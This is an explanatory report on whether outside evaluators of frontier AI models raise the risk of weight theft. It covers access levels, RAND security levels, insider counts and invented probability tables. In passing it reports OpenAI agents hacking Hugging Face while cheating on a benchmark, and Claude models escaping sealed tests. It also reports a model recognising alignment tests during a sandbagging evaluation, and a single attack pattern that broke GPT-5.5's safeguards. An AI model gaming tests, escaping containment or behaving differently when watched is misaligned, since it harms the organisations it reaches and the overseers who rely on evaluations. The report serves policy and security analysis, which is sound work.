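# Outside Evaluators of Frontier AI Models and the Risk of Model Theft

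## Evaluators, model weights and levels of access

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, typically a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The companies that build these models run them on their own servers and guard them closely, but they also let outsiders test the models, often before release. Government institutes, specialist firms, nonprofits and some academics check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold. These evaluators need access to do this work, and an attacker may try to use the same access. Whether it makes a model easier to steal depends a good deal on the kind of access and on what counts as stealing.

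### Weights, APIs and who might want a copy

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Most users don't have access to them. They send queries through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on the developer's servers, and receive only its answers. The developer can therefore monitor what people ask, block some requests and close accounts. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic says it banned accounts whose owners misused Claude, after finding uses that could support biological weapons development.

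Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model without going through the developer. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". He was describing models that companies give away, but a thief with suitable hardware would be in much the same position. The thief could remove the safety training, and the developer could not see the queries or take back the copy.

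An outsider can also get much of a model's value without its weights, through distillation. This means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one until it reproduces many of the same abilities. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through APIs, cloud providers and resellers. Anyone who can open enough accounts can attempt distillation, so there is no particular need to go through an evaluator.

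Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main parties likely to want model weights. They drew on 39 experts for the paper, which was written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, and they concede that some of the threats in it remain hypothetical. A competitor would save the cost of training, and a state would gain an industrial and possibly a military asset. Criminals would like a model that never refuses, but they have had an easier option than theft. The maker of WormGPT, a hacking tool launched in 2023, claimed to have taken an openly available model and trained it further on malware data. Because these attackers differ greatly in skill, the research institute RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the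 most capable states.

### The evaluators and their work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

The best-known evaluator outside government is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers supply model access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research* page. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that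 the developer did not intend. Irregular, a security firm, concentrates on cyber abilities and has tested one of OpenAI's models on cryptographic challenges. Academics form a looser group that includes Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies how to evaluate AI systems. She told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that results become less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

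The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Several developers therefore use the same evaluators, and an intruder who compromised one of them might gain a foothold at more than one company.

Some evaluators have recently begun placing staff inside AI companies. Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff started working at Anthropic's offices in October 2026. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, under rules that limit what they can access.

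Some evaluators' tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Related "uplift" studies measure how much a model helps a person who attempts such a task. Other tests attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's specialists found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from GPT-5.5 across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators also study a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when left to itself. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose by leading it to understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only its answers would have missed that its reasoning traces contained marked signs that it recognised an alignment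 test in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison condition.

Developers have practical reasons to want outside evaluations. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), says that they validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders can bring expertise a company lacks, especially in classified fields where the developer may not have the necessary data. Governments, for their part, do not want to take a company's word. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's assurance. These reasons for wanting outside tests do not make the tests especially reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood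 Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from results beyond the settings of the test. Improving the tests would be an argument for granting deeper access, and without that improvement even a small risk of theft looks harder to justify.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much confidential information they receive about it, and how long they have to test it.

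**AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, but sees nothing of the model's internals. The evaluator may still get much more than a customer does, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited text of the model's reasoning) and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. AL1 is enough for METR's time-horizon test, in which evaluators give a model software tasks and estimate the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning. AL1 is limited because evaluators cannot sample every possible input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off.

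**AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators can see log-probabilities (the model's estimates of how likely each next token is) and can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data of their choosing. Fine-tuning requires this level of access. An evaluator who suspects that a model's refusals hide a dangerous ability can train the model to stop refusing and then test for the ability, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. However, log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture to someone who analyses enough of them. Charnock and colleagues still judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today and unlikely to pose significant security risks.

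**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) and its gradients (which show how changing each weight would alter the output). Evaluators need this access to, for example, alter the activations mid-run and see whether a capability appears that ordinary prompting never brought out. This access also makes it easier to reverse-engineer parts of the model and conceivably to recover weights.

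In the literature, "white-box access" can mean either holding the weights file or working on a model that somebody else holds, and the risk of theft is very different in the two cases. Hurel and colleagues borrow these three levels but include full access to weights, architecture and training data in AL3. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning, and note that an evaluator could use such tools through an API or on the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

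The word "checkpoint" can also mislead. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, including its weights, but METR's access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol only allowed it to query the model. OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the resources offered included checkpoints, source code and training data. That goes well beyond what Charnock and colleagues found in January, when no outsider had publicly tried white-box methods on a closed model. But such access does not necessarily let assessors take the weights off OpenAI's premises.

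### Four different harms

Discussions of evaluator security tend to conflate four harms that require different kinds of access. A measure that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the others.

*Theft of weights* means that someone obtains a working copy of the model's file. An evaluator adds to this risk by holding the weights, having access to the systems that store them, or having credentials that an intruder could use to get closer to the weights.

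*Leakage of trade secrets*, such as how a company trains its models, can happen through a document, a conversation or somebody's memory. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and trade-secret theft over information about the data centres where Google trains its models. Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people familiar with the talks who say that Anthropic and OpenAI fear staff embedded by evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the METR team because evaluators may also work for other companies. A rival who learned the architecture would save time and money, but would still have to train a model.

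*Misuse by someone with access* leaves the model where it is. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to assist a cyberattack. Ordinary customers can also do harm. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. The developer can end this kind of harm by cutting off the account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy.

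*A tested model acting outside its test environment* does not involve a thief. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide covers both cases in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR came in to investigate both. These cases are evidence about how well companies contain their models during tests, but poor evidence that evaluators leak weights, even though "breach" can describe either problem.

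One harm can still lead to another. An attacker who steals an evaluator's login can misuse the model at once, and may then look for a way to reach something more valuable. Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each category of risk for each type of access in their Access–Risk Matrix, and warn that access that looks low-risk can be a first step towards something worse. How often that step succeeds depends on what separates the evaluator's account from the weights.

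### Four views on access

People disagree about evaluators largely because they differ on how well the separation between access to a model and possession of its weights would hold against a capable state. Some argue that every additional outsider enlarges the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could try to get in, including people and partner organisations), so developers should keep outside access to a minimum. Others argue that evaluators add little to the risk of theft, because most of them only query a model and a thief has better targets elsewhere. A third group, which considers deep access both necessary and dangerous, would follow defence practice and require evaluators to hold security clearances, which governments grant after background investigations, and to work in facilities approved for classified material. Others favour a technical solution, in which developers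 build interfaces and protected hardware that let evaluators inspect a model thoroughly without ever holding its weights.

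## The view that outside access should be kept to a minimum

People who want to keep outside access to a minimum argue that if a developer's security is good and an evaluator's is mediocre, a sensible thief will target the evaluator. A small nonprofit has little hope of keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and once the model is stolen, neither the nonprofit nor the developer can undo the theft. They therefore want developers to give access to as few organisations as possible, however honest and careful those organisations are.

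Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how someone might steal a frontier model. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 methods of attack. The case for minimal access relies mostly on RAND's recommendation to strictly limit who can access the weights, though RAND does not argue that developers should shut evaluators out.

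### Weak holders and strong attackers

One of the 38 methods is to look for a spare copy, such as a backup or a researcher's working file, that is less well protected than the original. RAND's experts estimated that against an ordinary technology company with basic security, this would succeed more than 80% of the time for a state operation and 40–60% of the time for a criminal syndicate. These figures are rounded opinions, and "success" means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights. An evaluator with its own copy of a model would hold such a spare copy on a network that the developer does not run.

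RAND also lists suppliers that have access to an organisation's data. Hackers based in China used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background-check files of millions of federal employees. The thieves who took customer data from the retailer Target started with its heating and ventilation contractor. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that security is "sort of a weakest-link game". Evaluators are in a similar position to these contractors, because they have a legitimate connection to the developer but their own separate security.

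How weak a link has to be depends on who is pulling at it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by "operational capacity", or OC:

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
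| OC3 | Crime syndicate or industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND places insiders in OC3, even though a disgruntled employee has nowhere near $1 million to spend, because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. One of them could therefore reasonably use an OC4 operation against an evaluator that held a valuable model.

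The five security levels correspond to the five classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3. An evaluator that held weights a foreign state wanted would therefore need SL4. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level hacking. Even SL3 requires two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. An evaluator with 50 employees would need to turn half of them into security staff to meet SL3, and triple in size to meet SL4. It could rent some of this protection from a cloud provider, but RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the storage rules at SL4.

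Large organisations can be breached too. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers hid a backdoor in one supplier's software updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the backdoor reached 18,000 organisations and that the attackers used it to install malware at more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months. A state that can breach the Pentagon could surely breach a small evaluator, but it might also be able to breach the developer, which makes it less clear how much risk the evaluator adds.

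The claim that nobody can recall a stolen copy is the easiest to accept. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA after it leaked in 2023. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Nevo cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, against less than half a cent to produce 1,000 tokens with a finished model. He accepts that how soon a stolen model goes out of date matters for economic competition between countries, although he thinks a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. It matters much less if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, because the model can still do it after a better one comes out.

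### People, copies and interfaces at each level

RAND offers the levels as benchmarks to help security teams calibrate, and says they are not a formal standard. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. On the three matters that bear most on evaluators, they come to this:

| Level | Who may have access to the weights | Where copies may sit | How people reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees; no number given | Mainly cloud data centres, but other places too | Ordinary access controls, with a log of who used the weights and when |
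| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole relevant development team; no number given | Servers only, never laptops; extra copies allowed under the same rules | Internal network or VPN, with a hardware security key |
| SL3 | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access | A few centrally managed locations, on machines without less secure uses | Hardened interfaces, or an isolated network |
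| SL4 | SL3 limits, and no third parties | Setups physically separate from the outside world | Simple, specialised hardware at every external connection, with a physical limit on output |
| SL5 | As SL4, and nobody works on the system alone | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices inside a protected setup | Outside connections to the isolated network only where production depends on them |

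At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, provided that the system restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections and in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. Only 20 may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. These limits do not apply to people who only send queries and read answers, as RAND expects the public to do, so an evaluator with black-box access does not take one of the 100 places.

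The restriction on output is meant to make theft too slow to be worthwhile. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one account would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, but fifty would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since compressed or partial copies may work well enough, which would cut the 20 months to two. Fifty such quotas are also hard to reconcile with RAND's suggestion to keep total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. The number of accounts therefore matters even when nobody can copy the file outright, and any accounts given to evaluators would add to it.

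Some of the work evaluators most want to do conflicts with these rules. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its user full access to the weights. At SL3, a researcher could use this software only on the isolated network. The same restriction would apply to an outside evaluator with white-box access, unless the developer built a safer interface.

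RAND's experts disagreed about how far to limit the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice much less difficult, because people pose less risk if they cannot copy the weights.

Nevo argued for giving access to few people because small doubts about each person quickly add up. He doubts that the head of any AI company has 50 employees whom they are 98% sure would never steal the weights, given that someone might bribe, extort or persuade them. If 50 such people all had full read access, the chance that none of them leaked the model would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak would be nearly two-thirds. The 98% is only an illustration, and the calculation doesn't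 specify the period over which a leak might happen.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued mainly over details at SL3. They disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The rules that most restrict outsiders come at SL4, where the experts were least sure what works.

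### Where outsiders appear in RAND's levels

RAND does not discuss the organisations this debate concerns, government institutes and nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, so readers have to infer its view of them from its remarks about other outsiders.

Some of RAND's remarks support keeping outsiders away. In its list of attack methods, RAND warns that employees "or third-party auditors" could have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker with their credentials could use to launch the next step of an attack. RAND does not specify the kind of auditor, but the description fits an embedded evaluator well. It also describes how an investor could press a company into a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access, without the company realising that a hostile party is behind it.

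The rules on third parties become stricter from SL2 to SL4. At SL2, the developer reviews its suppliers' security. At SL3, any supplier that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer, and no third-party "service" may have access to the weights. A visiting evaluator working on the developer's isolated network might still be allowed access at SL3, if they counted as one of the 50 people and not as a service. That exception is gone at SL4, where RAND says the developer should have a clear policy of never giving third parties access to the weights or to the protected setup around them.

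An SL4 developer could still let evaluators query the model, but an SL3 rule would limit what they could ask. RAND wants developers of sufficiently capable models to watch for and block queries about dangerous content and attempts to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safeguards), and to have no separate API without these controls. People who test for dangerous capabilities send such queries, and METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. RAND mentions no exemption for evaluators. Presumably a developer could make one and monitor it closely, but a strict reading of the benchmark would rule out some of today's black-box testing as well as the deeper kinds.

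However, RAND requires outsiders to test a system's security from SL2 upwards. An SL2 system can be considered secure only after an accredited outside firm has reviewed it and tried to break in. At SL3, the developer hires an elite outside team, shows it the system's design and code, gives it an employee's credentials so it can act as a malicious insider, and grants whatever further access it needs to test other parts of the system. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. RAND does not explain how such a team would test a setup that third parties may never enter.

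Later RAND work also relies on outsiders. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to improve developers' security, after studying seven existing American regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They expect government-enforced standards to provide the highest security. Under that option, officials would audit and inspect developers and carry out their own penetration tests. Two weaker options involve audits by independent assessors. RAND's repeated reliance on outsiders is hard to reconcile with citing it for the view that every outsider is a liability.

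A team that tests a developer's security brings some risk of theft, but it may find the hole that a thief would have used, so the overall risk can fall. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help build a weapon provides a real benefit by showing how dangerous the model is, but does nothing to make the weights safer. Such an evaluator can only increase the risk of theft, and the question is by how much.

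### The weakest-link calculation

Nobody has published a yearly chance of theft for any developer or evaluator, so the figures below are invented. Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that an evaluator with a full copy has a 5% chance of losing it. If the two chances are independent, the model stays safe with a probability of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The combined chance of theft is then 14.5%. Other cases work the same way:

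| Developer's chance | What outsiders have | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | 10% |
| 10% | One full copy, at 5% | 14.5% |
| 1% | Nothing | 1% |
| 1% | One full copy, at 5% | 5.95% |
| 1% | Four full copies, at 5% each | 19.4% |
| 10% | One indirect route to the weights, at 0.1% | 10.09% |
| 1% | One indirect route to the weights, at 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 1% | Four indirect routes to the weights, at 0.1% each | 1.4% |

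The evaluator accounts for less than a third of the total risk when the chance of the model being stolen from the developer is 10%, but more than four-fifths once the developer has cut its own chance to 1%, even though the evaluator's security has not changed. The developer has spent a great deal to become ten times safer, but the model is only about two and a half times safer. With four such evaluators, the model is in more danger than it was when a careless developer held the only copy.

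The same pattern appears in Nevo's calculation about employees. Ten outsiders with full read access, each 98% likely not to leak the model, would raise the chance of a leak from 64% to 70% at a company where 50 employees already had such access. If the company had cut that number to ten, they would raise the chance from 18% to 33%. This is the best argument for minimal access, because it gets stronger as developers follow RAND's advice.

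Evaluators add much less risk if they hold copies of the weights only briefly, and almost none if they never hold them. The bottom rows of the table cover evaluators that have no copy and give a thief only an indirect path to the developer's weights. Each one barely changes the total, and even four of them beside a well-defended developer raise it only to 1.4%. If the evaluator with a 5% annual risk kept its copy for a month and then actually deleted it, its chance of losing the copy would be about 0.4%, and the total beside a 1% developer would be about 1.4% instead of 5.95%.

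### Are the chances independent?

The two chances are probably not independent. A developer and an evaluator may use the same cloud provider or the same vulnerable software, so that one flaw exposes both. This overlap lowers the combined chance of theft, because in some of the years when the evaluator would lose the model, the developer would have lost it anyway. The combined chance is always at least the larger of the two chances and at most their sum. For the careless developer, that range is 10% to 15%, and the evaluator may add nothing. For the careful developer, it is 5% to 6%, so most of the risk comes from the evaluator however the two chances are related. The figure for four evaluators is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 5% to 21%, and would be near the bottom of that range if all four had the same weaknesses.

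A more serious problem is that the calculation treats attacks as falling on developers and evaluators at random, which conflicts with the argument's premise that thieves choose the weakest holder. Suppose a thief has time for only one attempt. If that attempt has a 10% chance of success against the developer and 5% against the evaluator, the thief attacks the developer, and the evaluator's copy makes no difference. If the developer's figure is 1%, the thief attacks the evaluator instead, and the chance of theft rises from 1% to 5%. Real attackers can try more than one target, so the true risk should lie somewhere between this example and the table. Either way, a developer with poor security has little reason to worry about its evaluators until it has improved its own security.

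The strength of the attacker matters for the same reason. The developer and the evaluator are probably both safe from a hobbyist. If RAND was right that nobody could yet reliably stop an OC5 operation, the developer's own chance of losing the model to one might be 90%, and evaluators could add at most ten percentage points. Evaluators add the most risk when the attacker is one that a good developer can stop but a small nonprofit cannot, which probably means crime syndicates and the routine operations of state-backed groups. These are serious threats, but people who argue for minimal access usually cite the most capable states, and restricting access might do rather little against those states' top-priority operations.

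### Do evaluators hold copies at all?

In all the alarming rows of the table, the evaluator has a full copy of the weights. None of the arrangements described so far clearly involves one. METR, which has its own controls on the material it receives, only queried GPT-5.6 Sol, and even white-box methods can be used without the weights leaving the developer's servers. If this is typical, the rows with a 0.1% route are closer to present practice than those with a 5% copy, and the risk of theft is a weak reason to turn evaluators away.

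RAND does expect some copies of a model to leave the developer's premises. It lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the settings in which models need protection. At SL5, it would put these copies inside sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release the weights. An evaluator could in principle host such a device, although RAND knew of no existing version in 2024.

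Embedded evaluators are the hardest to place in the table. They don't need to take anything away, but OpenAI's offer to its assessors included checkpoints and source code, and people who work inside a developer may have accounts on its internal network. Both the 0.1% and the 5% are invented figures. The 0.1% may well be too high for someone who only sends queries, but it could be much too low for someone with an internal account, and RAND's warning about auditors' credentials is a reason not to rule this out.

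## The view that evaluators add little theft risk

People who want evaluators to have more access worry more about bad evaluations than about leaks. If an evaluator sees too little of a dangerous model and judges it safe, the developer may release it to millions of users. Supporters of more access accept that an evaluator could leak something, but think this is unlikely for four reasons. Most evaluation doesn't require a copy of the weights. Evaluators are few compared with the employees, cloud providers and contractors who already work close to a model. An evaluator may find faults in the developer's own security, which makes theft less likely. Safeguards that other industries use can deal with much of the remaining risk.

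### What deeper access adds

Evaluators with black-box access cannot try every input, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that their results depend on which questions they think to ask. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators with black-box access also cannot test the model without its filters unless the developer switches them off. This matters for theft because a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filters.

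White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Gradients show which small change to an input would push the model closer to misbehaving, so evaluators need to guess less. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, to which they had full access, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. Evaluators can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access without seeing inside the closed model.

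Casper and colleagues also describe an evaluator who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, and report that no pandering appeared in the sample. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

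Some of the most useful access does not involve the model's internals. Casper and colleagues call access to source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Charnock and colleagues also count the time evaluators are given as a form of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With more time, evaluators could design new tests and rerun failed ones. This would reduce both false negatives, where they miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate the danger.

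*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice, and the method works whatever the model's design. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The case for deeper access is therefore strongest when evaluators want to know what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned or stolen it, and weaker when they want to know how it treats ordinary users.

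Even white-box tests do not require evaluators to hold the weights. Casper and colleagues compare what each kind of access allows, and every white-box test on their list also works under "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The only item on the list that requires unrestricted access is copying the parameters. This is good evidence that most evaluation needs no copy, although Casper and colleagues say that designing a sufficiently flexible and secure interface is an open research problem.

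### Evaluators beside other insiders

A developer already trusts many people who are not evaluators. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Cloud companies run the machines that hold the weights. Contractors who label training data also pose a risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of them obtained an API key and used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, though nobody took its weights.

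These insiders are surprisingly hard to count, as a public dispute about Anthropic showed. The dispute concerned the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will protect models with dangerous capabilities, and neither side was discussing evaluators. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic to making models at ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included corporate espionage teams.

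Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that the company was probably breaking this promise. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from the regions where customers can use Claude that its weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thought a competent espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could reach the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three had such a team, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

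Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments. A colleague whom Habryka calls Holden said the threat was outside the policy's scope. Anthropic had amended the policy in May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Holden thought this exclusion could cover people at partner companies.

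Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Holden's reading would exempt about 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Holden doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and thought that most people who met the definition worked at Anthropic. He later explained that he had meant only people with authorised access, so the commitment still covered other data-centre staff. Anthropic seemed to him well protected against them, but Habryka remained doubtful.

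The clauses they argued over come from version 2.2, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is organised around risk reports and a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that its weights will remain highly protected against most attackers, but that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. It promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today. The public version of the roadmap mentions insiders without defining them, so it is unclear whether a cloud partner's staff count.

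The more insiders there already are, the less evaluators add to the risk of theft. If METR's six embedded staff had the same access as everyone else in the group, which they probably don't, they would enlarge a group of 50 to 100 people by 6–12%, but a group of 2,000 to 3,000 by only 0.2–0.3%. If Habryka is right about how many people could reach the weights, six evaluators seem to make little difference.

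However, a thief looks for the easiest way in, which may be through a small organisation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more people near the weights than any evaluator does, but also far larger security teams. Anthropic writes in the roadmap that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Outside test environments can have basic faults. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment allowed Claude models to reach the internet, although no thief was involved.

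The comparison with other insiders is convincing for evaluators who only query a model, since someone who broke into their network would find API credentials but no weights. It is much less convincing for an evaluator with a copy of the model or an account on the developer's internal network. The risk that developers take with cloud companies also does not justify taking another with evaluators. Developers need cloud companies to run their models, so the case for evaluators has to depend on what evaluators contribute.

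### When a reviewer makes theft less likely

Outside evaluators might improve developers' security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making, and the risks they cover would include model theft.

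Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 audit relies less on what the company tells auditors and requires more access to confidential information. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

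Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that an outside review finds enough faults to cut this to 7%. Suppose also that the reviewer adds a 2% chance of theft. By the weakest-link formula, the combined chance is 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or 8.9%, so the model is safer with the reviewer than without. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and modest changes can reverse the result:

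| Developer's chance before review | After review | Added by reviewers | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 7% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% from each of two reviewers | 10.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In the third row, the second reviewer finds nothing new, and the model is at greater risk of theft than if nobody had reviewed it. The last two rows assume that a review removes the same share of a careful developer's risk, which may overstate the benefit, since a careful developer has fewer faults to find. Even so, a reviewer who adds 2% nearly triples the risk. The review makes such a developer safer only if the reviewer adds less than about 0.3%, which probably rules out holding a copy of the weights for long. The offsetting benefit is therefore a good argument for giving security reviewers broad access to a developer with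 poor security, and for narrowing that access as the security improves.

Any particular figures would need a lot of evidence. For the fall from 10% to 7%, one would want the same skilled team to attack the developer before and after it fixed the faults, and some way to tell whether the developer would have found those faults anyway. For the evaluator's 2%, one would want penetration tests of its network, a record of any stolen credentials, and a list of the systems its accounts can reach. A record without thefts would not be enough, because even if ten evaluators each worked for five years without one, the true yearly chance for each could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, assuming someone would have noticed a theft.

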